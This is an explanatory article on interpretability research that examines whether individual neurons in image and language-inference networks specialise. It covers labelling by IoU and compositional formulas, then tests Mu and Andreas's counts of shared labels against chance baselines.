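# Do Individual Neurons Specialise? How Often Concepts Recur Across Neurons as Explanations Grow Longer

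## What does it mean for a neuron to specialise, and how is a neuron given a label?

An artificial neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron, or unit, is one entry in such a list, and its activation is the value of that entry for a given input. Nobody chooses what a neuron in a middle layer responds to. It is a by-product of training, which adjusts the connections between layers until the network's final answers are good. Even so, some neurons respond to things that people have words for. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows one neuron that fires (has a high activation) for table lamps, another for bicycle wheels and another for people, each in a different network.

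Such cases raise the question of whether each neuron in the layer specialises in its own concept or many neurons share a common set of concepts. Neuroscientists have long asked a similar question about brains, and AI researchers have adopted their nickname for a cell that responds to exactly one thing, the "grandmother cell". *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) still treats the match between single neurons and single concepts as a fundamental question in both fields.

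*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, whether or not people can interpret it. Experiments that label neurons use a narrower definition, in which a concept is a named property, such as "water" or "the hypothesis contains the word sitting", that an input or a region of an image either has or lacks. If a neuron responds very reliably to something the experimenters had no name for, it will look in their results as if it responds to nothing in particular.

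### One neuron with many concepts, one concept in many neurons

A one-to-one match between neurons and concepts can fail in two ways, and it is easy to run them together.

A neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, in which case it is called polysemantic. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe unit 4e:55 of the image classifier InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether the neuron was responding to a visual feature that these share, they used images optimised to make it fire. Those images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no shape common to all of them.

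Many neurons may also respond to the same concept. In ResNet-152, a network that classifies scenes, Bau and colleagues found that units 1573 and 1718 of the same layer match "dog" about equally well. Both units could respond only to dogs. Conversely, the polysemantic unit 4e:55 could be the only neuron in its layer that responds to the fronts of cars. Counting polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't show how many neurons share a concept, and a layer can have many neurons of both kinds.

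Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, examined the two questions separately in AlexNet, an older image classifier. They found that most concepts needed several filters (their word for the neurons of an image network) and that many filters helped to encode several concepts. Some of this follows from the number of neurons, because a layer with fewer neurons than independent concepts cannot give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others, as *In Search of Grandmother Cells* points out. This limit is the starting point for the idea of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

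How neurons are labelled also depends on how finely concepts are divided. Olah and colleagues report that curve neurons come in families whose members respond to the same curve at different angles. The whole family shares one concept if the only available label is "curve", but each neuron has its own if there is a label for every angle. The same ambiguity affects whether a neuron counts as polysemantic. Fong and Vedaldi examined an AlexNet filter that fires on sheep, horses and cows, which are three concepts, or one if "torso of a farm animal" is an available label.

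### From activations to a one-word label

Bau and colleagues label neurons by calculation instead of by eye. They start with a probing dataset, a collection of inputs annotated with concepts and used only to find out when neurons fire. Their dataset, Broden, has 1,197 visual concepts, ranging from scenes and objects to textures and colours. Most annotations apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's front leg is annotated as "cat", "leg" and "black".

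The researchers freeze the network and run every image through it. A neuron in a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks of this period, computes the same function at every position of the image, so its output for one image is a coarse grid of values called the activation map.

A threshold then turns the grid into a yes or no. For each neuron k, Bau and colleagues collect the activations a_k over all positions in all images and pick the level T_k that only the highest 0.5 per cent exceed:

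P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

They interpolate the activation map to the size of the annotations and mark every position where the value reaches T_k. The marked positions form the neuron's activation mask. Because the threshold is relative, every neuron's mask covers roughly the same small share of the dataset, however strongly the neuron fires.

The next step compares the mask with each concept in turn. The measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

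IoU(k, C) = |M_k ∩ C| / |M_k ∪ C|

Here M_k is the set of positions in the mask, C is the set of positions with the concept, and the bars stand for the number of positions in a set. The numerator is the number of positions in both sets, and the denominator is the number in at least one of them. The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the first three. For the label "dog", two images both show a dog and make the neuron fire, and three do at least one of these, so the IoU is 2/3. "Cat" gets 1/3, "animal" gets 3/6 and "pet" gets 3/3. IoU therefore falls when a label is too narrow or too broad. The share of firing images that show the concept is 100% for "animal" as well as for "pet", so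 that measure doesn't penalise a label for being too broad. The share of the concept's images on which the neuron fires is 100% for "dog", so that measure doesn't penalise a label for being too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for both faults, and IoU was one of five that passed.

In the last step, the neuron receives the concept with the highest IoU as its single-concept label. Bau and colleagues count the neuron as a detector of that concept only if the IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, but they report that networks rank the same at other thresholds. They also asked people to check the labels. For the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classifies scenes, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels as descriptions of what the neuron fired on, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. For the layer nearest the image, the figures were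 37 and 82 per cent. Both comparisons include only neurons for which raters had already agreed with a human interpretation, so they somewhat overstate the method's accuracy.

A neuron that matches several concepts gets only the top-scoring one as its label, so a one-word label cannot show that the neuron is polysemantic. A neuron that responds to something absent from Broden gets the nearest available word, or a score too low to count.

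### From one word to a formula

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the masks and the IoU but uses logical formulas as labels, joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. In the example of the six animals, suppose the dataset had no concept "pet". The best single word would be "dog", with an IoU of 2/3, while the formula "dog OR cat" would reach 1. OR widens a label, AND restricts it to places where two concepts coincide, and NOT excludes a concept.

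Mu and Andreas applied this to two networks. The image model is a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. They labelled the 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer with 1,105 concepts and kept the threshold at the top 0.5 per cent. The language model performs natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They examined the 1,024 neurons of its last hidden layer on 10,000 sentence pairs.

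In the language version, each input is a whole sentence pair, so there is no map of positions. The concepts are mostly the presence of a common word or part of speech in the premise or hypothesis, plus four levels of word overlap between the two sentences. These neurons never output less than zero, and Mu and Andreas count any activation above zero as firing. One neuron may therefore fire on half of the pairs and another on almost none, and they left out neurons that fired on fewer than 500 pairs. They also added an operator that joins the five words closest in meaning to a given word. A typical result is unit 15, which fires mainly when the hypothesis contains "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping" and pushes the model towards the answer "contradiction".

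With 1,105 concepts and the connectives AND, OR and AND NOT, there are about 12 billion ways to chain just three different concepts. That is too many to try, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. They take the ten single concepts with the highest IoU, join each of them to every other concept in every permitted way, and keep the ten formulas with the highest IoU from the resulting 33,000 or so. They then add another concept to each of these ten in the same way, and repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length N. With N = 1, the method is the same as Network Dissection.

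A toy case from *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) shows why to keep ten candidates when only one will become the label. The case has six positions, and the neuron fires at positions 1, 2 and 3.

| Label | Positions covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 2/5 |
| B | 1, 2, 4 | 2/4 |
| C | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 2/5 |
| A AND B | 1, 2 | 2/3 |
| C AND NOT A | 3 | 1/3 |
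| (C AND NOT A) OR B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3/4 |

The best formula with two concepts is "A AND B", but adding C to it makes it worse. The best formula with three concepts extends "C AND NOT A", which scores poorly at length two. A search that kept only the top formula at each length would discard "C AND NOT A", while a beam of ten keeps it. With more than a thousand concepts, a beam of ten is sometimes too small. La Rosa and Gilpin found that when concepts overlap, between 10 and 40 per cent of beam-search formulas are not the best available.

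Longer labels can show that a neuron is less specialised than its one-word label suggests. Unit 106 of the image model is labelled "bullring" when only one concept is allowed, with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 at length three and 0.17 at length ten, where the formula includes bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and the like, and excludes football fields and railings. The neuron responds to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the single concept that fitted best.

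### How much of the firing a formula explains

Across the image model, the mean IoU rises 68 per cent, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Mu and Andreas saw little improvement beyond that length and used formulas of ten concepts for the rest of their image analysis. In the language model, scores were still rising past length 30. Some gain was to be expected in any case, because a longer formula has more ways to fit.

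Even after a gain of 68 per cent, a score of 0.099 is low. The formula and the firing overlap on about a tenth of the area that at least one of them covers. The score is low partly because the mask is small, covering about 0.5 per cent of all positions. A concept that covers 5 per cent of positions could not score above 0.1 even if it included every firing position.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, calculated what share of a neuron's mask lies inside its label. A large concept does not lower this share, so concept size is a weaker explanation for low values. For the last layer of a ResNet-18, the share was 14 per cent with single concepts and only 15 per cent with formulas of three concepts. Roughly 85 per cent of the strongest firing therefore happens where the formula does not hold.

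Mu and Andreas concede that there is "considerable unexplained behavior" and suggest it may come from noise in the activations, mistakes by the neurons, or concepts missing from Broden. If missing concepts are the main cause, the neurons may be far more orderly than their labels make them look. We can't determine the cause from the IoU alone.

### What 128 neurons looked like on inspection

A formula such as "A OR B OR C" may describe one idea that the dataset has no word for, or three unrelated things. To find out which was more common, Mu and Andreas manually examined 128 randomly chosen neurons from the image model, along with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31 per cent were polysemantic, meaning they fired for at least some unrelated concepts. Unit 21, which fires for bookcases and fire stations, is one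 of the polysemantic neurons.

Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 50 had formulas whose words are clearly related, such as words for towers or for things in bathrooms. Another 28 had formulas whose words have little to do with each other, although the images look similar. For example, the objects in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails, which Broden does not annotate. The remaining ten had formulas that exclude part of a concept.

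The vertical rails show how much the 69/31 split depends on the inspector. If nobody had noticed them, that neuron would have been classed as polysemantic. Unit 5, with the formula "slum OR toilet OR pantry", counts as a detector of debris, while unit 13, with "islet OR cavern OR canopy", counts as polysemantic, and another inspector might well have classed them differently. La Rosa and colleagues, who repeated the exercise on 128 neurons with a wider range of activations, call such judgements subjective and their own figures only an indication. The 31 per cent seems best read the same way. It also describes how many concepts one neuron responds to, so two neurons that both fired for towers would both have counted as meaningful.

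### Two meanings of "specialization"

In their main text, Mu and Andreas use "specialization" for formulas of the form "L1 AND NOT L2", which they found in ten of the 88 meaningful neurons. The standard example is unit 483, which has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" and fires for water that is not blue. Specialization in this sense describes the content of one neuron's label, and one can establish it without looking at any other neuron.

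In the appendix, Mu and Andreas apply the same word to a whole layer. They count how many neurons have the same label, find that repeats almost disappear as the formulas grow, and conclude that the formulas show "significant specialization in neuron function". In this sense, a neuron is specialised if no other neuron in the layer has its label. This sense bears on whether each neuron has its own function. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), a neuron is instead specialised if its incoming weights line up with a single cluster of inputs, though it may not fire mainly for that cluster.

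In Mu and Andreas, a neuron can be specialised in the main text's sense without being specialised in the appendix's sense. This is true of two neurons in the image model that share the label for water that is not blue when formulas may contain up to three concepts.

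## How often do neurons share a concept as the labels get longer?

The paper Mu and Andreas submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2020 did not count shared labels. A reviewer asked whether some neurons had similar formulas, which formulas were most common, and whether different vision models arrived at the same ones. The reviewer guessed that several neurons might look alike at length three but that all might differ by length six. Mu and Andreas then counted the labels in their image and language models and added both counts in an appendix. They base their claim that neurons specialise across a whole layer on these counts.

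### The two networks and their vocabularies

The image model learned to classify scenes from Places365, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of place. Mu and Andreas labelled the 512 neurons that form the last stage before the network's answer, choosing from 1,105 concepts. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, used the same set but dropped 12 concepts with fewer than five examples. The remaining 1,093 are 468 scenes, 518 objects, 96 parts of objects and 11 colours. There are about twice as many concepts as neurons, so each neuron could in principle have had a different concept.

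The language model classifies how one sentence, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. If two men on bicycles are competing in a race, then people are riding bikes (entailment). If a dog is running on the beach, it can't be at home sleeping (contradiction). A man navigating a boat may or may not be steering a large yacht down a lake (neutral). The model learned the task from the 570,000 human-written pairs in Stanford NLP's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*.

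One part of the model condenses each sentence into a list of 512 numbers. The model then joins the two lists with their difference and their product, which makes 2,048 numbers, and passes these through two layers of 1,024 neurons. Mu and Andreas labelled the neurons in the second layer, again the last one before the answer. They made two concepts from each of the 2,000 most common words, one for its presence in the premise and one for its presence in the hypothesis. Parts of speech and four levels of word overlap brought the total to more than 4,000 concepts.

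### Two measures of repetition

Mu and Andreas report two figures for each maximum formula length N. The mean concept count is the number of labelled neurons divided by the number of distinct labels, so it equals 1 if no label repeats. Concept uniqueness is the percentage of distinct labels that belong to exactly one neuron.

| Measure | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model: mean concept count | 2.61 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
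| Image model: concept uniqueness | 42% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Language model: mean concept count | 3.30 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Language model: concept uniqueness | 39% | 86% | 96% | 100% |

In the image model, the average one-word label covers between two and three neurons. By length three, almost all the repetition is gone. In the language model, repetition starts higher and declines more slowly, but none remains at length ten.

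### From labels to neurons

The image model's 42 per cent at length one is the share of labels that belong to only one neuron, not the share of neurons that have a label to themselves. If three of a layer's four neurons have the label "house" and the fourth has the label "car", half of the two labels are unique, but only a quarter of the neurons have their own label. The gap between the two percentages grows as the repeated labels cover more neurons.

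Mu and Andreas do not give the share of neurons, but it follows from their figures by simple arithmetic. For the image model at length one:

- 512 neurons / 2.61 neurons per label ≈ 196 different labels
- 42% of 196 labels ≈ 82 labels with a single neuron, and therefore 82 neurons
- 82 / 512 ≈ 16% of neurons

The other 430 neurons share 114 labels, or nearly four neurons per label. The proportion of neurons with their own label is the concept uniqueness divided by the mean concept count, because the number of neurons cancels out. At length three, that is 0.97 / 1.03, or about 94 per cent.

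The language model's layer has 1,024 neurons, but the count includes only those that passed a cut-off of 500 sentence pairs, and Mu and Andreas don't report how many did. The number can be worked out from their list of the most repeated one-word labels. The ten labels on the list cover 17, 14, 8, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 neurons, 59 in total. Since the tenth label covers only two neurons, any repeated label not on the list must also cover exactly two.

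Let D be the number of different labels. Of these, 0.39D have one neuron each. The remaining 0.61D are repeated, and all but ten of them have two neurons each. The number of neurons n is therefore

n = 59 + 2(0.61D − 10) + 0.39D = 39 + 1.61D

The mean concept count gives a second equation, n = 3.30D. Solving the two equations gives D ≈ 23 and n ≈ 76. A set of 76 neurons and 23 labels, nine of them unique, reproduces both published figures for length one exactly.

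The results for longer formulas also fit a total of 76 neurons. At length three, Mu and Andreas list nine repeated formulas covering 22 neurons, which leaves 54 neurons with their own label and makes 63 labels in all. Uniqueness is then 86 per cent, as published, and the mean number of neurons per label is 1.21, slightly above the published 1.20. At length five, three formulas are each shared by two neurons, so 70 neurons have their own label, and both figures match the published ones.

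Another part of the appendix allows a rough check. Mu and Andreas print the first 25 neurons that passed the cut-off, skipping four already shown in the paper, and the last one printed is unit 390. So about 29 of the first 391 units passed, and at the same rate about 76 would pass in the whole layer.

| N | Image model: different labels | Image model: neurons with their own label (of 512) | Language model: different labels | Language model: neurons with their own label (of about 76) |
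|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 82 (16%) | 23 | 9 (12%) |
| 3 | 497 | 482 (94%) | 63 | 54 (71%) |
| 5 | 507 | 502 (98%) | 73 | 70 (92%) |
| 10 | 512 | 512 (100%) | 76 | 76 (100%) |

The change is much larger when counted by neurons than by labels. In the image model, concept uniqueness a little more than doubles between lengths one and three, while the number of neurons with their own label grows almost sixfold.

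The language result covers only about 7 per cent of the neurons in its layer. Many of the excluded neurons never fire and are called dead. The rest fire rarely, and would include any neuron that responds only to one uncommon word. The cut-off may therefore have removed some of the most specialised neurons and kept those that fire on many kinds of sentence, which are more likely to share a broad label.

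### Which one-word labels repeat

These are the ten most repeated one-word labels in each model:

| Image model | Neurons | Language model | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool table | 15 | premise contains a noun | 17 |
| house | 12 | hypothesis contains a noun | 14 |
| corridor | 11 | hypothesis contains a preposition | 8 |
| cockpit | 10 | word overlap above 75% | 4 |
| bed | 10 | hypothesis contains an "-ing" verb | 4 |
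| bakery shop | 9 | hypothesis contains "in" | 3 |
| bathroom | 9 | hypothesis contains a full stop | 3 |
| alley | 8 | hypothesis contains "sitting" | 2 |
| airport terminal | 8 | hypothesis contains a determiner, such as "the" | 2 |
| car | 8 | hypothesis contains "for" | 2 |

The ten image labels cover 100 neurons, about a fifth of the layer, so the repetition is spread over many concepts. In the language model, the repetition is concentrated, with the two noun labels alone covering 31 of the 76 neurons.

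We can learn little from the noun labels about what those neurons do. "Noun" here means a singular noun, since plurals are a separate concept, and most descriptions of a scene contain one. If a concept were true of every sentence pair, its IoU with a neuron would equal the share of pairs on which the neuron fires, so a neuron that fires on half of them would score 0.5 whatever made it fire. Unit 473 seems to be an example. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis. Its IoU is 0.586, far above most others, yet Mu and Andreas describe the neuron's function as "unclear". Many of the 31 neurons may share the label only because no narrower concept fitted them.

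Some of the image labels are weak too. Mu and Andreas count every neuron's best label, however poor the match. They print the formulas of units 0 to 39, without selection. At length one, 14 of these 40 neurons have an IoU below 0.04, Network Dissection's threshold for a detector. At length three, only two of the 40 are below that threshold.

### How neurons with the same word come apart

Five pairs of these 40 neurons share a one-word label: "auditorium", "badlands", "house", "corridor" and "bed". The two neurons in each pair have different formulas at length three.

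In three of the pairs, both neurons' labels keep the shared word and add others. Unit 29's label becomes "house OR porch OR town house", and unit 20's becomes "house OR motel OR zen garden". Mu and Andreas describe unit 29 as responding to house façades and unit 20 to houses and decks. The two badlands neurons differ more, with unit 33's label adding desert sand and oases and unit 18's adding needleleaf forests and slot machines. Mu and Andreas class unit 18 as polysemantic.

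In the other two pairs, the shared word disappears from at least one formula. Unit 25's formula keeps "corridor" and adds saunas and elevators. Unit 37 was also labelled "corridor", but its best three-concept formula is "airplane cabin OR subway interior OR berth". Neither of the two neurons labelled "bed" keeps that word. Unit 34 gets "child's room OR dorm room OR youth hostel", and unit 39 gets "pool table OR pillow OR swimming pool", which Mu and Andreas interpret as flat surfaces. The label "bed" had scored only 0.028 and 0.038 for these units. Sharing that label does not show that this layer had two bed detectors.

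These pairs suggest that a good part of the repetition at length one occurs because single words are coarse labels. The neurons in a pair may still be related. A house façade and a house with a deck have a lot in common, and two formulas count as fully different even if they differ in only one concept.

The auditorium pair shows how sensitive the count is to this rule. At length three, unit 3 has "auditorium OR movie theater OR indoor theater", and unit 17 has "auditorium OR movie theater OR conference center". At length five, the only formula that still repeats in the image layer is "auditorium OR indoor theater OR conference center OR movie theater OR silver screen". Mu and Andreas don't name the two neurons that share it, but they are probably units 3 and 17, because each unit's ten-concept formula begins with these five concepts. If so, the two neurons share a label at lengths one and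 five but not at lengths three and ten.

### What still repeats at lengths three and five

Mu and Andreas list these formulas as the most repeated at length three. P stands for "the premise contains" and H for "the hypothesis contains".

| Image model | Neurons | Language model | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| pillow OR (bed AND bedroom) | 4 | P noun AND NOT overlap above 50% AND NOT H "outside" | 4 |
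| sink OR toilet OR bathtub | 3 | P noun AND NOT H "for" AND NOT H base-form verb | 3 |
| auditorium OR movie theater OR conference center | 2 | NOT H "sleeping" AND (P noun OR H plural noun) | 3 |
| sink OR toilet OR countertop | 2 | H noun AND NOT overlap above 50% AND NOT H "outside" | 2 |
| pool table OR arcade machine OR slot machine | 2 | H "for" OR H possessive pronoun OR H "to" | 2 |
| pool table OR golf course OR fairway | 2 | H noun AND NOT overlap above 50% AND NOT H "there" | 2 |
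| greenhouse OR vegetable garden OR herb garden | 2 | P noun AND NOT overlap above 75% AND NOT H "outside" | 2 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 2 | P noun AND NOT H "for" AND NOT H possessive pronoun | 2 |
| living room AND (sofa OR cushion) | 2 | H "eating" OR (H preposition AND NOT overlap above 50%) | 2 |
| street AND sky AND white | 2 | | |

The image list stops at ten formulas, but the published figures for length three are consistent with 13 or 14 repeated formulas, shared by about 30 neurons in total.

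Most of the image formulas that still repeat name things that go together, such as bathroom fittings or kinds of garden. They seem to be better evidence of shared concepts than the one-word labels, because two neurons' labels must contain the same three concepts, combined in the same way. "Pool table" now appears in two repeated formulas. One combines it with amusement arcade machines, and the other with golf courses and fairways, which are flat and green like the table's cloth.

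In the language model, seven of the nine repeated formulas still contain a noun concept. Most of these start from "contains a noun" and exclude sentence pairs that share many words or contain a particular word. Neurons that had the same label at length one get different labels depending on which word the search excludes, and some formulas differ only in whether that word is "outside" or "there".

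Three formulas still repeat in the language model at length five, each for two neurons. The formula for one of these neurons, unit 390, holds if the hypothesis contains a proper noun, or if it contains a preposition, a possessive pronoun or "to" but not the "there" of "there is". The printed formula for unit 390 has its parts in a different order from the version in the list of repeats, so Mu and Andreas seem to have put formulas into a standard form before counting, with "A OR B" and "B OR A" treated as the same label.

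For the image model at length five, the list and the published figures don't quite agree. The list has one repeated formula, shared by two neurons. That would give the layer 511 different labels, 510 of them used by only one neuron, and a mean concept count of 512/511. The mean would round to 1.00 and the share of unique labels to 100 per cent, but the table has 1.01 and 99 per cent, which would require at least three repeated formulas. The discrepancy hardly affects the result, because between 97 and 99.6 per cent of the neurons have their own label whichever is right.

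The search method adds further uncertainty. In a ResNet-18 of the same kind, La Rosa and Gilpin found that beam search missed the best three-concept formula for 9 per cent of neurons. The missed formulas were only slightly better, raising the mean IoU of the affected neurons from 0.073 to 0.077. But even a small improvement can change a neuron's label, which matters when counting exact matches. Nine per cent of 512 neurons is about 46, more than the 30 or so that share a formula at length three. A complete search could therefore create or remove a number of matches, though it would be unlikely to restore the repetition seen at length one.

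### What Mu and Andreas concluded, and what they left open

Mu and Andreas take the fall in repetition in both models as evidence that neurons specialise more than Network Dissection's one-word labels had shown.

The neurons and their activations are the same at every formula length, and only the labels change. The conclusion therefore depends on neurons already differing at length one, with single words too coarse to show it. The bed and corridor neurons support this. But there are far more formulas than words, so matches would become somewhat rarer whatever the neurons responded to.

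Giving every neuron the same maximum formula length also matters, because the IoU almost always rises when the search can add another concept, so the search rarely stops at one word. Makinwa and colleagues tried a different stopping rule on the same kind of ResNet-18. They defined detection accuracy as the share of images containing the labelled concept in which the neuron fires on that concept, and lengthened a formula only while this share kept rising. Under this rule, 245 of the 512 neurons kept a one-word label.

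Mu and Andreas count only about 196 different one-word labels in the layer. If the labels are the same in both experiments, at least 49 of the 245 neurons (20%) must repeat a label that another neuron already has. However, detection accuracy can stay high even when a label is too narrow, so the 245 one-word labels don't prove that one word is enough for those neurons.

Mu and Andreas examined only the last hidden layer of each network and list the other layers as an open question. They also left for later the reviewer's question of whether different vision models learn the same concepts, though their experiments with altered images hint at an answer. In the ResNet-18, a neuron for non-blue water contributes to the answer "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a swimming hole picture blue, several networks changed their answer to "grotto", which suggests that these networks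 had learned a similar association. Another neuron responds to both clean rooms and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the ResNet-18 changed its answer to "clean room", but the other networks did not.

Later researchers have compared vision models directly, though not by counting the labels of single neurons. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, developed a method for finding which concepts two networks share and which only one has. They traced some differences between models to concepts that one had learned and the other represented poorly. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a single dictionary of concepts learned from several vision models at once. Many of these concepts appeared consistently across models with different designs and training, though some models,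 such as DinoV2, also had their own.

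## Would longer labels look unique even if neurons did not specialise?

Almost no two neurons in a layer have the same long formula, and Mu and Andreas conclude from this that neurons specialise. The finding is good evidence for that conclusion only if unspecialised neurons would share formulas more often, which is doubtful. There are so many possible formulas that two neurons would hardly ever get the same one by chance, and even two neurons that fire in almost exactly the same places can get different formulas.

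### How many labels there are to choose from

La Rosa and Gilpin give a general count. With c concepts, o connectives and formulas of up to n different concepts, the number of possible labels is the sum, for k from 1 to n, of

o^(k−1) × c × (c − 1) × … × (c − k + 1)

The first concept in a label can be any of those available. Each later concept needs a connective and must differ from those already in the label. With the image model's 1,105 concepts and three connectives, there are 1,105 possible labels with one concept, about 3.7 million with two, 12.1 billion with three and about 130 million billion with five.

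These figures overstate the variety somewhat, because "A OR B OR C" appears six times, once for each order. Three given concepts can be chained in 54 ways, but only 23 are logically different. Counting only these leaves about 5.2 billion three-concept formulas, still about ten million for every neuron in the layer.

### What random labels would look like

Suppose that each of the 512 neurons drew its label at random, regardless of what the neuron does, with every label equally likely. The expected number of different labels is c(1 − (1 − 1/c)^512), where c is now the number of available labels, and the expected number of labels that occur exactly once is 512(1 − 1/c)^511. The layer has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs of neurons, and each pair matches with probability 1/c, so the expected number of matching pairs is 130,816/c.

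| Image model | N = 1, random | N = 1, actual | N = 3, random | N = 3, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different labels | 410 | 196 | 512 | 497 |
| Labels that occur once | 79% | 42% | 100% | 97% |
| Pairs of neurons with the same label | 118 | over 800 | 0.00001 | about 20 |

The actual numbers of neuron pairs with the same label come from the repeated labels that Mu and Andreas list. A label on 15 neurons makes 105 pairs, and the ten most common one-word labels together make 472. The other repeated one-word labels must add at least about 360, however they are spread over the remaining neurons.

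At length three, random labels would be unique in practically every case. The 97 per cent that Mu and Andreas found is slightly below that, so near-total uniqueness at this length is not evidence that neurons specialise. Surprisingly, about 20 pairs of neurons still share a formula, whereas random labelling would produce even one such pair in fewer than one layer in ten thousand.

By this measure, repetition exceeds chance by much more at length three than at length one. Matching pairs of one-word labels are about seven times as common as chance predicts, while matching pairs of three-concept formulas are around a million times as common.

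Neurons share labels about as often as they would if each drew its label at random from 156 equally likely words at length one, or from about 6,500 equally likely formulas at length three. Between those lengths, the number of labels effectively in use grows about forty-fold, while the number available grows eleven-million-fold.

The language model shows the same pattern. Its labelled neurons, about 76 of them, form 2,850 pairs. If labels were drawn at random from 4,000 concepts, less than one pair would match at length one, but the listed repeats imply about 280 matches. Eighteen pairs still match at length three and three pairs at length five, though chance would produce practically none at either length.

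### Why a lottery is a crude comparison

For several reasons, even unspecialised neurons would share labels more often than they would if labels were drawn uniformly at random.

Concepts differ greatly in size. Because image masks are so small, a concept that covers a large part of the dataset cannot score well, and neither can one that appears in only a handful of images, which leaves far fewer than 1,105 plausible candidates. In the language model, by contrast, the search picks very common concepts such as "contains a noun" by default. A search may also return the same few labels when activations have no clear pattern, as happens in untrained networks.

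The neurons are not independent either, because they all receive the same inputs from the layer below and training adjusts them all for the same task, telling scenes apart.

Beam search also narrows the choice, because it picks a three-concept label from about 33,000 candidates, not 12 billion. In an extreme case, all 512 neurons would have the same ten formulas in the beam, and their labels would be drawn at random from the extensions. Among the 130,816 pairs of neurons, the expected number with matching labels would be 130,816 / 33,000, or about four, and slightly more because some extensions are equivalent. The layer would still have around 508 different labels, more than the 497 it actually has.

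So the lottery makes the 20 pairs seem more surprising than they are, and a realistic baseline would predict more of them. Even with that baseline, we couldn't infer from unique labels that neurons specialise, because even neurons with identical beams would nearly all have different labels.

### Two near-copies with different formulas

A defender of Mu and Andreas could object that the alternative to specialised neurons is a layer in which many neurons do the same thing, not random labels, and that such neurons would get the same formula. This is correct for exact copies, because the search has no random step and so gives two neurons with identical masks the same label at every length. Since all 512 formulas differ at length ten, no two neurons are exact copies.

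A unique label doesn't rule out near-copies. Suppose a small dataset has 40 pixels of "sink", 30 of "toilet", 20 of "bathtub" and 20 of "countertop", and these concepts never overlap. Unit X fires on 100 pixels, of which 30 are sink, 20 toilet, 11 bathtub, 10 countertop and 29 unannotated. Unit Y fires on the same pixels, except that it swaps one bathtub pixel for another countertop pixel, which gives it 10 bathtub and 11 countertop. The two masks share 99 pixels and together cover 101, so their IoU is 98 per cent.

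| Label | IoU with unit X | IoU with unit Y |
|---|---|---|
| sink | 30/110 = 0.273 | 30/110 = 0.273 |
| sink OR toilet | 50/120 = 0.417 | 50/120 = 0.417 |
| sink OR toilet OR bathtub | 61/129 = 0.473 | 60/130 = 0.462 |
| sink OR toilet OR countertop | 60/130 = 0.462 | 61/129 = 0.473 |
| all four, joined by OR | 71/139 = 0.511 | 71/139 = 0.511 |

With one concept, both neurons are labelled "sink". With three, X gets the formula with "bathtub" and Y gets the one with "countertop". Concept uniqueness rises from 0 to 100 per cent, although the neurons are as alike as before and the choice between the labels depends on one pixel in a hundred. With four concepts, the two neurons share a label again. The two auditorium neurons in the image model seem to follow a similar pattern.

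Both bathroom formulas come from the real list of repeats at length three, where they count as different labels, one shared by three neurons and the other by two. The five neurons might be near-copies, or they might form two groups that respond to bathrooms in different ways. The formulas aren't enough to tell which, because they don't show how much the masks overlap.

At length ten, the concepts that make a label unique often add very little to its IoU. Unit 30 has the formula "balcony interior OR dinette OR control tower" at length three, with an IoU of 0.088. The longer formula also excludes doors, curtains and armchairs, which raises the IoU only to 0.089. For unit 0, a detector of bars and counters, the extra concepts raise the IoU from 0.106 to 0.107. A neuron that shared unit 30's three main concepts but excluded lamps instead of curtains would still count as having a unique label.

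### When the search misses the best formula

Comparing labels also assumes that each neuron has its best formula, which beam search can't guarantee. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that trying every formula would take about 400 million hours per neuron. In November 2025 they published a method that finds the best formula without an exhaustive search.

Their method works by ruling out large groups of formulas at once. It starts by rewriting the IoU as

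IoU = I / (|M| + E)

where |M| is the size of the neuron's mask, I is the number of positions in the mask that the formula covers, and E is the number of positions that it covers outside the mask. A good formula has a large I and a small E.

La Rosa and Gilpin then separate the positions with exactly one annotation from those with several. For positions with one annotation, they can calculate every connective's effect exactly. OR adds the positions of the two concepts, AND removes them all, and AND NOT keeps those of the first concept. For positions with several annotations, the result depends on how the concepts overlap, so they calculate only the highest and lowest possible values.

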